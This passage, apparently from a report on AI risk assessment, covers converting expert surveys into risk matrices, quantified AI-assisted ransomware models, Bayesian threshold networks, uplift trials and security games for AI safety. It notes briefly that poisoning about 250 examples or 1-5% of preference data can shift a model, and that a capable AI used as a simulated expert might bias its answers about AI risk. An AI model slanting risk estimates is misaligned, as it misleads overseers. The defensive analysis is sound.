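
MIT presents its own results as a matrix of severity and likelihood in *AI Priority Risk View*. An assessor who wants to use survey results in a different matrix must convert them to that matrix's time period and severity scale. The invented hospital table in the first section uses yearly chances, so the MIT figure of 21.5% over five years becomes about 4.7% a year, which rates High. The panel's 0.3% by 2030 becomes less than 0.1% a year, which rates only Medium, although the panel was considering a far larger disaster.

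Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook has separate columns for larger disasters, and its users can choose a period of about five years. The calculations below count only deaths and use the smallest number that meets each survey's definition:

| Estimate | Chance | Deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 1 million | 8 |
| The same, with mitigations | 12% | 1 million | 8 |
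| MIT study, competitive dynamics, with mitigations | 7% | 1 million | 7 |
| Panel, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 800 million | 8 |
| Panel, overall | 0.3% | 800 million | 8 |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 800 million | 8 |
| Panel, rapid AI progress | 1% | 800 million | 9 |

The MIT study and the panel now agree on level 8, though in different cells. The panel's estimate implies at least 2.4 million expected deaths (0.3% of 800 million), while the MIT figure implies 215,000 if every catastrophe killed exactly a million people. So a much lower probability does not necessarily mean a smaller risk. The MIT figure could also be far too high for this column, since some experts may have been thinking of financial or political catastrophes.

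An assessor who combines the probability from one survey with the severity from the other can get almost any high rating. A 0.3% chance of a million deaths is level 6, while a 21.5% chance of 800 million deaths is level 9.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. Their examples are guidelines for dams, which makes the comparison awkward, because their study also counts a $100 billion loss without deaths as a catastrophe. But the panel's much lower estimate, a 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030, leads to a similar conclusion. It is roughly 1 in 1,500 a year, well above the UK nuclear regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant for a single death.

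Answers to narrower questions are easier to place in a matrix. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert answered 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In the workbook, with a period of one year, this increase raises the risk level from 6 to 7. The estimates still depend on the experts' judgment, but they cover one kind of harm, one number of deaths and one period, and they show how much of the risk the experts attribute to AI. Some researchers ask even narrower questions, about single steps in an attack.

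## Quantified models of AI-assisted attacks

A quantified risk model sets out an attack step by step, puts a number on each step and calculates the total. When a survey question covers a whole catastrophe, by contrast, each expert has to imagine how it would happen. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, place the risk matrix halfway between verbal ratings and full calculation, and want AI developers to calculate risk in full. They treat a capability score as only one input to that calculation.

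The most detailed method so far comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the company frameworks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is meant to support statements such as "if a model scores above this level, yearly damage will probably exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare directly with a risk threshold.

### From a scenario to a simulation

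For deliberate attacks, the method estimates four factors and multiplies them:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In the first of six steps, analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues got 560 combinations, so they kept only the common, realistic ones in which AI was likely to help. They grade attackers from hobbyists to top-priority operations by the most capable states, using a scale from the research institute RAND.

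Analysts then break each attack into stages. Small stages are easier to estimate and show where a defence would do the most good, but they can be too narrow. An expert asked whether a state could break into a network can draw on the record of such break-ins. That record is less help when the question is about one particular way in, and the analysts may overlook other ways in.

The third step is to estimate a baseline for each factor without AI, using past rates, incident reports and expert review. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right figure.

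The fourth and fifth steps bring in AI. For each factor, analysts pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that tests a similar skill. Experts then imagine an AI model that can solve a certain task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at this stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their estimates, in a variant of the Delphi method. The estimates link benchmark scores to risk, even for models that do not exist yet.

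Finally, analysts fit a probability distribution to each answer and run a simulation that draws a value for every factor and calculates the loss. They repeat this many times to produce a range of losses. Each run takes all its values from one expert's distributions, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates are used together.

### A ransomware model in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their worked example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in internet-facing software. They copy the firm's data, encrypt it and demand a ransom. These are some of the baseline estimates:

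| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
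| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The ransom figure is an average that includes the roughly 70% of victims who pay nothing. For six more stages, such as gaining administrator rights and copying the data out, the most likely values are between 70% and 90%. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives 6.4%.

The first column below uses these most likely values. The second uses invented values for a case in which AI draws in five more groups, lets each make 50 more attempts, and raises the chances of getting in, running code and gaining administrator rights to 70%, 65% and 80%.

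| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $815,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $104 million | $339 million |

No single change in the second column is large, but together they multiply the loss by 3.25. Someone using a risk matrix who assessed each change separately might have left every rating unchanged.

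The baseline is much less certain than these totals suggest. Varying only the number of groups, from 1 to 40, changes the loss from about $10 million to $417 million. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten groups by assuming 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others, and applying rough fractions for skill, choice of target and method.

The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The two larger estimates were based on a success rate of about 10%. Recalculated with the 6.4% success rate that the stages imply, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the model's range.

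Multiplying the most likely values also underestimates the average loss, because several of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. A common approximation for the average is (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6. For the number of groups, this gives (1 + 40 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5 instead of 10. Averaging every factor this way raises the baseline loss from $104 million to about $162 million. This is one reason to run a simulation instead of multiplying best guesses.

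### When the stages depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct only if each one is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all firms have poor defences and half have good ones. Each stage of an attack works 90% of the time against a poorly defended firm and 10% of the time against a well-defended one, so its average chance of success is 50%. For a two-stage attack, multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, halfway between 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% (0.1 × 0.1), because an attacker who has passed the first stage is probably inside a poorly defended firm. With nine stages, multiplying the averages gives 0.2%, while the true figure is about 19%.

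Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous stage. In the two-stage example, the right answer for the second stage is 82%. An expert who pictures an average firm at both stages will say 50%, and the mistake will not be visible in the arithmetic.

For alternative routes, assuming independence instead overstates the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker can try two ways into the same firms, each with an average success rate of 50%, treating them as independent gives a 75% chance that at least one works. The true figure is 59%, because a firm that blocks one will probably block the other.

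The factors can also be correlated. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks should attract more attackers, but they do not model this link. Suppose AI is equally likely to be useful, with 20 groups succeeding 12% of the time, or useless, with 10 groups succeeding 6% of the time. Multiplying the averages (15 groups and 9%) understates the expected number of successes by 10%. The error would be larger if AI also raised the number of attempts per group and the damage in the same cases.

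### Results for nine kinds of attack

The nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage against a weapons manufacturer by a leading state. The other seven are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies. Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI: the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the second level is probably more relevant now.

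Expected losses rose in seven scenarios with the 2025 models, most of all for email fraud, and were higher still with the hypothetical model. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly increased their chance of success or the damage they caused. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

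These findings depend heavily on who made the estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only ransomware against small firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other scenarios, the researchers took estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists.

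On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the AI model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A few very high outcomes pulled their average above at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

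One expert gave an estimate for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were hardly wider.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the 2025 models appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder an attacker, but part of the drop occurred because they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For example, the 75, 200 and 500 attempts in the table above average about 229. If an estimator answers 180, 210 and 240 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises but the average falls to 210.

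Translating test scores into the model adds another error. The best available result on BountyBench came from an OpenAI system that solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The risk model needs a single level, so the researchers used a formula that treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved only two of those, as well as three harder ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the numbers more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack benefits most from AI, and for giving critics specific figures to dispute. That seems right, although the two scenarios with falling risk show that even the direction of a change can be an artefact.

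### A network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 paper whose first author is also Jackson, starts with the decision a developer or regulator faces rather than with the attack. It proposes estimating the probability that a threat has crossed a limit at which they have promised to act, for example by pausing a release or ordering an audit. Jackson and colleagues summarise the proposal in their workshop paper.

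The threshold proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine the stages of one attack, whereas the proposal's network represents the wider situation, including defences.

A small invented network shows how this works. Two causes, the AI's capability and the strength of defences, determine the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion:

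| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 30% | 10% |
| Low capability | 5% | 1% |

If analysts think there is a 40% chance that capability is high and a 50% chance that defences are strong, the overall chance is 9.8%. Suppose the regulator's limit is 15%. If a new test shows that capability is high, the chance rises to 20% and the regulator must act. If inspections also show that defences are strong, it falls back to 10%. A risk matrix has no rule for revising a rating in this way, and a capability threshold would not account for the evidence about defences.

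However, the tables grow quickly as causes are added. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, but one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to estimate most of them from little data. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot show attacks leading to better defences, which then change the attacks. Analysts can represent this by repeating the network for each month or year, but that requires even more estimates.

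### Estimated and measured uplift

Experiments can measure some of the values that experts otherwise have to guess for these risk models. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants AI help and compare their results with those of participants who work without it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

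By contrast, the biosecurity experts surveyed in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* thought that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic fivefold. The two results are compatible because the forecast covered epidemics caused by any kind of attacker, while the trial measured laboratory work by beginners. Still, the trial gives reason not to assume that an AI model's good answers in a written test will lead to success in the laboratory.

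The trial does not show that uplift was zero. If few people complete a difficult set of tasks, a study of this size can miss a large effect. For instance, with two groups of equal size, a doubling from four successes to eight would not be statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are far more capable.

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over uplift studies partly because uplift studies are expensive and soon out of date. Some are impossible, since nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and have them attack a real weapons manufacturer with and without AI. But an uplift study can check a single stage of a risk model. If experts think AI raises novices' chance of success at some task from 20% to 40%, researchers can test that before anyone uses the figure to calculate the risk from a stronger system.

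### What the workshop left unresolved

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts agreed that benchmark scores are not enough for a risk model, but records of real incidents have faults too. Reporting is selective, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline for how they would perform without it.

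The participants had no satisfactory way to handle dependence between factors. Assuming independence is seldom justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, will probably also be good at hiding it. But modellers must estimate each link they add, and the number of pairs that might be linked rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. When data are poor, these extra estimates can create more uncertainty than they remove.

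Validation is harder still, because there are no past AI catastrophes against which to check risk models or expert forecasts. The workshop suggested partial solutions. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones matter, test single stages in experiments, and keep a list of assumptions to review when a stronger AI model appears. They can also build several models with different structures. If the same safeguard comes out best in all of them, that is useful to know even when their damage estimates differ widely. Using AI models as simulated experts could weaken this check, because their estimates reflect their training data, and a more capable model might even bias its answers about AI risk.

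The experts also noted that many current models may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because a set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can be enough to show that a safeguard is worth adopting or that a limit has been crossed, but it cannot show that a system is safe to release.

### Attackers as frequencies

The ransomware model represents attackers by a number of groups and a number of attempts. If small firms improved their defences enough to halve the chance of success, the expected loss would also halve, from $104 million to $52 million. But the estimate of 400 attempts is based on how many a group needs to collect about one ransom a month. By the same reasoning, a group that succeeded half as often would try twice as often if it had the time, perhaps by using AI for some of the work, and the expected loss would return to $104 million.

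Criminals can also change their methods. Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p group, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data, now increasingly only steals it. In February 2024, law enforcement disrupted LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, and the number of ransomware groups listing victims then rose from 43 to 68. The researchers left defenders' responses to AI out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. The models do not calculate what an attacker would do next, so someone has to notice when either side changes its plans and enter new numbers.

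## Game models of attackers and defenders

The number of attackers in the ransomware model stays fixed until an analyst changes it. Terrorism analysts have long argued about a simpler formula with the same weakness: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would cause. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula to decide which infrastructure to protect first.

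### Why attack scores mislead

Cox (2008) points out in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the probability of an attack depends on the defence, and objects that the formula ignores correlations among threat, vulnerability and consequence. Brown and Cox (2011) add in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that these correlations can reverse a ranking.

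Suppose site A has no guards on half of all days. Attacks always succeed on those days and always fail on the others, so its average vulnerability is 50%. Site B always has guards, but they stop only 30% of attacks, so its vulnerability is 70%. Each site has a 10% chance of an attack on an average day, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The formula gives an expected loss of $50,000 a day for A and $70,000 for B. But if attackers strike A only when the guards are away, every attack there succeeds, and A's true expected loss is $100,000 a day.

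Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

Attack B works better for both groups. Attack A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will think attack A is four times as likely to succeed as attack B and will strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences drove everyone to attack B, and each group's success rate there stayed the same, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. An AI company could make the same mistake if its records of misuse did not separate amateurs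 from skilled groups.

Ezell, who had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attackers have. This is a good objection, but it also applies to game models, because whoever builds one must decide what the attacker knows.

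Cox's alternative is to work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and then choose the defence that leaves the defender best off. This is a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits first.

### Targets, coverage and four payoffs

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker then picks one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) formally defines this game. The defender has some resources, such as guards, usually too few to protect every target. A defence plan gives each target a coverage *c*, the probability that a guard is there when the attacker strikes.

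Each target has four payoffs. Two are for an attack on the target when it has a guard (one for the defender and one for the attacker), and two are for an attack when it has none. Adding a guard must make an attack on that target better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The attacker's average payoff from a target is

*c* × (attacker's payoff with a guard) + (1 − *c*) × (attacker's payoff without a guard)

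and the defender's average has the same form. The attacker learns the coverage of every target, though not where the guards will be on the day, and strikes wherever its own average is highest. The defender chooses the coverage with this response in mind.

The two players' payoffs need not be exact opposites, because an attacker may also care about publicity or the cost of the operation. In Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, a sample target has these payoffs:

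| | With a guard | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

The attacker's average payoff at coverage *c* is −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*), or 30 − 40*c*, which falls to zero when coverage is 75%. If the attacker can also choose not to attack and get zero, any coverage above 75% will deter an attack on this target, so the defender doesn't need to guard it all the time.

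### Two targets and one guard

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 4 to the attacker. For simplicity, assume the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and an attack on a guarded target gives both players zero.

Suppose the guard is at the larger target with probability *c* and at the smaller one with probability 1 − *c*. The attacker can expect 10(1 − *c*) from attacking the larger target and 4*c* from attacking the smaller one. The two are equal when 10 − 10*c* = 4*c*, so *c* = 5/7. The guard is then at the smaller target with probability 2/7, and the attacker can expect 20/7, or about 2.9, from either target.

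| Coverage of larger target | Attacker's average from larger target | Attacker's average from smaller target | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5/7 (about 71%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The defender cannot do better than 20/7. The attacker would expect more from the smaller target and strike there if the defender covered the larger one more, and would strike the larger one if the defender covered it less.

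A ranking by value correctly puts the larger target first. But if the defender always guards that target, the attacker takes the smaller one and the defender loses 4. Updating the ranking does not help, because whenever the guard moves, the attacker switches to the unguarded target. The best plan is to divide the guard's time between the two targets, and a ranking cannot specify that division.

Randomizing ends this chase because the attacker can learn how often the guard is at each target but not where the guard will be today. A fixed weekly rota of five days at the larger target and two at the smaller gives the same coverage, but an attacker who learned it would strike the larger target on a day when it was unguarded, causing a loss of 10. The probabilities also matter. If the defender tosses a fair coin each day, the expected loss is 5, which is worse than always guarding the larger target.

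Some targets should get no protection. If there were a third target worth 1, the attacker would ignore it, because attacking either of the other two still yields 2.9 on average. A defender who divided the guard's time in proportion to value (10 to 4 to 1) would guard the largest target only two-thirds of the time and would lose 3.3 on average.

These results depend on the attacker responding to the defence. An attacker who chose between the two targets by tossing a coin would strike the smaller one half the time, wherever the guard was. Keeping the guard at the larger target would then give an average loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is lower than 2.9. Ranking by expected loss is right for hazards that don't respond to the defence, such as storms.

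The defender may not know whether the attacker watches the defences before attacking. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender can often use the same plan either way. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best plan against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium plan when both sides choose at the same time. Airport patrols that cover one place at a time meet this condition. Air marshals may not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, but the result still nearly always held in randomly generated games. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

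### Airports, flights and harbours

US security agencies have used such games for years. At Los Angeles International Airport, a system called ARMOR helped police decide where to put checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. The Federal Air Marshal Service used IRIS to assign marshals to flights, and the Coast Guard used PROTECT to plan its patrols.

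The assignment of dogs to terminals had only about 800 possible combinations, so a computer could check them all. The air marshals' problem was far larger, since US airlines then flew about 27,000 domestic flights and more than 2,000 international ones each day. Even 10 guards and 100 targets give 17 trillion combinations. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided listing them all by noting that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it has a guard. Their method calculates the probability that each of the 100 targets is guarded, instead of a probability for each of the 17 trillion combinations.

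Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. They cite two benefit-cost studies. One, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, covers the airport and air marshal systems. The other, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), covers ten research products for the Coast Guard. Both came out of a programme at the University of Southern California, and von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, summarize its results:

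| System | Cost (2017 dollars) | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $530 million |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | $0.7 million | $36 million |
| ARMOR (Los Angeles airport) | $1.1 million | $29 million |

The three net benefits add up to about $594 million, consistent with Kim and colleagues' claim of more than $100 million. Without the air marshals, though, the total would be only $64 million, so the claim depends on that one estimate.

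"Saved" is also an imprecise word for these benefits. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues classify ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving but PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability, which is an estimate of what better security is worth, not money left in a budget. The air marshals' benefit also appears to be mostly a reduction in vulnerability.

The evaluators had to compare each system with an estimate of how well the agency had performed without it. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues call estimating this baseline "both challenging and indispensable". Nobody knows how many attacks the patrols prevented before or after the change. Farrow and von Winterfeldt found that they could still value a relative improvement in security under what they call a rationality assumption. Presumably they assume the agency was already spending a sensible amount, so its budget indicates what security is worth. If an agency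 spends $100 million a year on patrols and better schedules make them 5% more effective, the improvement would be worth roughly $5 million a year.

This is a reasonable way to estimate a benefit that nobody can observe, and Farrow and von Winterfeldt tested how their results changed with different inputs. But the figures are weak evidence that the game theory itself helps, because an agency should gain something by replacing a predictable schedule with any sensible random one, and software can also save planners' time. To isolate the game model's contribution, researchers would have to compare its schedule with a simpler random one that gives more weight to important targets.

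The evaluators were also not fully independent. The Department of Homeland Security funded both the systems and the evaluations, and the researchers who built the airport system worked at the same university as the evaluators. Benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects selected for the programme. The record does show that large agencies could run security games in their daily work, but no one has shown this for games about frontier AI.

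### Auditing data, testing models and assigning tasks

Kim and colleagues propose three uses of security games in AI safety. Milind Tambe, a co-author, also worked on the airport and air marshal systems. The paper appeared in the conference's Blue Sky Ideas Track and presents a research agenda, with no experiments or trial results.

The first proposal concerns training data. Developers often train a model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and someone could submit corrupt judgments to change how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such data meaningfully shifted a model's answers. Attacks on the much larger text datasets used earlier in training worked with about 250 corrupted examples, even as models and datasets grew.

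Developers cannot recheck all their data. They usually use filters, but attackers can learn to write examples that get through. In the proposed game, the targets are pieces of data or the people who supply them, and coverage is the chance that the developer audits a target. If corrupting one supplier's data would do 10 units of damage and corrupting another's would do 4, and the developer could audit only one, the calculation would be the same as in the example with two targets. The developer would audit the first supplier with probability 5/7.

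An attacker would rarely know the exact audit plan, but people who label data may notice whose work gets rechecked. Kim and colleagues therefore assume, as a cautious starting point, that the attacker can see the plan. To use the game, a developer would need to estimate how much damage each corrupted item could do, which is very hard when the data are noisy or several suppliers work together.

The second proposal concerns tests before release. A developer has a limited number of expert reviewers and weaker AI models to check a new system in areas such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be common but mostly harmless, while medical errors may be rarer and much worse. The game would determine how much review each area gets, and the reviewers would then choose their own tests. Kim and colleagues want the payoffs to reflect the worst outcomes rather than average error, and they note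 that there is no common way to describe what human reviewers, AI reviewers and automated tests can each detect.

In the third proposal, a company has several AI models of different cost and reliability and must decide which one handles each task. The tasks are the targets, and the company protects a task by assigning it a more reliable model. If the company always used its cheapest model for requests that seemed harmless, attackers would have an obvious place to try harmful ones. The company would have to assign models in real time and learn each model's weaknesses while doing so.

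The game fits some of these proposals better than others. Someone who corrupts training data chooses a target and can adapt to the audits, as an attacker at an airport can. In the other two proposals, the "attacker" may be a person looking for weak spots or uncertainty about where a model will fail. Ordinary errors do not move to the areas with the fewest reviewers. Assigning reviewers as if they did would be like using the 5/7 plan against the attacker who tosses a coin. It would take reviewers away from the areas where they would prevent the most harm.

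Many attackers can also strike more than one target. A person trying to misuse a chatbot can send requests about coding, medicine and law on the same afternoon. If the attacker in the example could strike both targets at once, the expected loss would be 10(1 − *c*) + 4*c*, or 10 − 6*c*. The best plan would be to always guard the larger target, for an expected loss of 4, compared with about 5.7 under the 5/7 plan. So before using a security game, a developer needs to know whether attackers can strike only one target.

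An airport also has a short list of terminals, while a general-purpose AI system has an open-ended list of tasks, and some failures appear only when models work together. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that researchers build test environments that resemble real AI systems. Such environments would be a good place to compare a security game with simpler ways of assigning reviewers.

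### What the defender has to know

Defenders rarely know what a target is worth to an attacker. Suppose the defender in the example still loses 10 or 4, but believes the attacker would gain 8 from the smaller target instead of 4. On that belief, the attacker's average gains from the two targets are equal when coverage of the larger target is 5/9. If the defender sets coverage slightly above 5/9, the attacker prefers the smaller target, and the defender's average loss is only 4 × 5/9, or about 2.2.

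If the belief is wrong and the smaller target is worth only 4 to the attacker, the attacker will strike the larger one, and the defender will lose 10 × 4/9, or 4.4. Under the 5/7 plan, the defender loses 2.9 whichever target the attacker chooses. A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can do better than 2.9.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists several objections to standard game theory. One is that it assumes common knowledge, meaning that all players hold the same beliefs about one another and know that they do. This is unrealistic for terrorists and hackers, who hide what they want and what they can do. The assumption is weaker in a Stackelberg game, where the attacker has to see the defence but does not need to know the defender's payoffs, although the defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs.

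Another objection is that people do not calculate as well as the players in a game model. Banks and colleagues argue that game theory therefore tends to recommend pessimistic and expensive defences. In the example, a defender who used the 5/7 plan against the coin-tossing attacker would lose 2.9 instead of 2. Some security games already allow for imperfect calculation. The Coast Guard's system uses a "quantal response" model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes make mistakes.

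Game theorists can also model several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that the known exact methods for such games are practical only for small problems and that the general problem is computationally hard even to approximate well.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is used to advise only one player, usually the defender. The analyst puts probabilities on the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs, and uses them to predict what the attacker will do. The defender then chooses the action with the best average result. The method does not require the two sides' choices to form an equilibrium.

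Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, set out the calculation for an attacker and a defender who act without seeing each other's choice:

1. Draw at random one possible set of attacker's goals, beliefs about the defence and beliefs about the chance of success.
2. Work out which attack would be best for an attacker with those goals and beliefs, and record it.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the estimated probability of that attack.
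4. For each possible defence, calculate the defender's average result across the predicted attacks and their outcomes, and choose the best.

If the attacker sees the defence first, the analyst repeats the prediction for each possible defence. The probability of an attack then changes with the defence, as Cox said it should.

The two-target example is small enough to solve without random draws. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the attacker values the smaller target at 8 and a 10% chance that the value is 4. The defender's losses are still 10 and 4.

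| Coverage of larger target | Loss if attacker's value is 8 | Loss if attacker's value is 4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5/7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Just above 5/9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The defender should choose coverage just above 5/9 and can expect to lose 2.4. This remains the best choice as long as the probability of the higher value is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the true probability were only 50%, the expected loss would be 3.3, and the defender would have done better with the 5/7 plan.

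The analyst can also be unsure how the attacker thinks. Banks and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each of several styles of reasoning. A level-0 attacker does not think about the defender. A level-1 attacker assumes the defender is level-0 and responds to that, a level-2 attacker assumes the defender is level-1, and so on. Experiments suggest that in most settings people rarely go beyond level 2. An analyst might assign equal probabilities to a level-0 attacker, a level-1 attacker and one who looks for an equilibrium, then calculate the best defence against the mixture.

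Advising only one player also reduces the number of estimates needed. According to Joshi and colleagues, in a basic game where *n* players choose at the same time, adversarial risk analysis requires *n* − 1 probability distributions, while a game-theoretic model of everyone's uncertainty about everyone else requires *n*(*n* − 1). With five players, that is 4 distributions instead of 20.

Joshi and colleagues apply the method to insiders, such as employees who steal data. The organisation first chooses its security measures, the insider attacks with those measures in mind, and the organisation then responds. One of their models includes the organisation's culture, because strict monitoring can make employees feel distrusted. They may then ignore security rules, which makes an attack easier. An AI company that wants to keep employees from stealing its models faces the same difficulty, which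 a table that gave monitoring a fixed benefit would not show.

The main weakness of adversarial risk analysis is that it still relies on guesses about the opponent. Instead of guessing the probability of an attack directly, the analyst has to guess what the attacker wants and believes, and how the attacker reasons. If the attacker cannot see the defence, the analyst also has to guess what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Banks and colleagues recommend ending this chain of guesses when there is no more information to draw on, and then using a distribution that favours no particular answer. They accept that every version of the method takes considerable effort.

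Breaking the problem into smaller questions may make it easier to answer, and Banks and colleagues cite research that found benefits in doing this. But Brown and Cox cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' predictions about other countries and political leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses. If experts are that poor at predicting what opponents will do, their guesses about what opponents want may not be much better.

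Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before acting, as in a security game, adversarial risk analysis recommends the same defence as a game with several types of attacker, provided the probabilities are the same. In that case, its contribution is a procedure for arriving at those probabilities.

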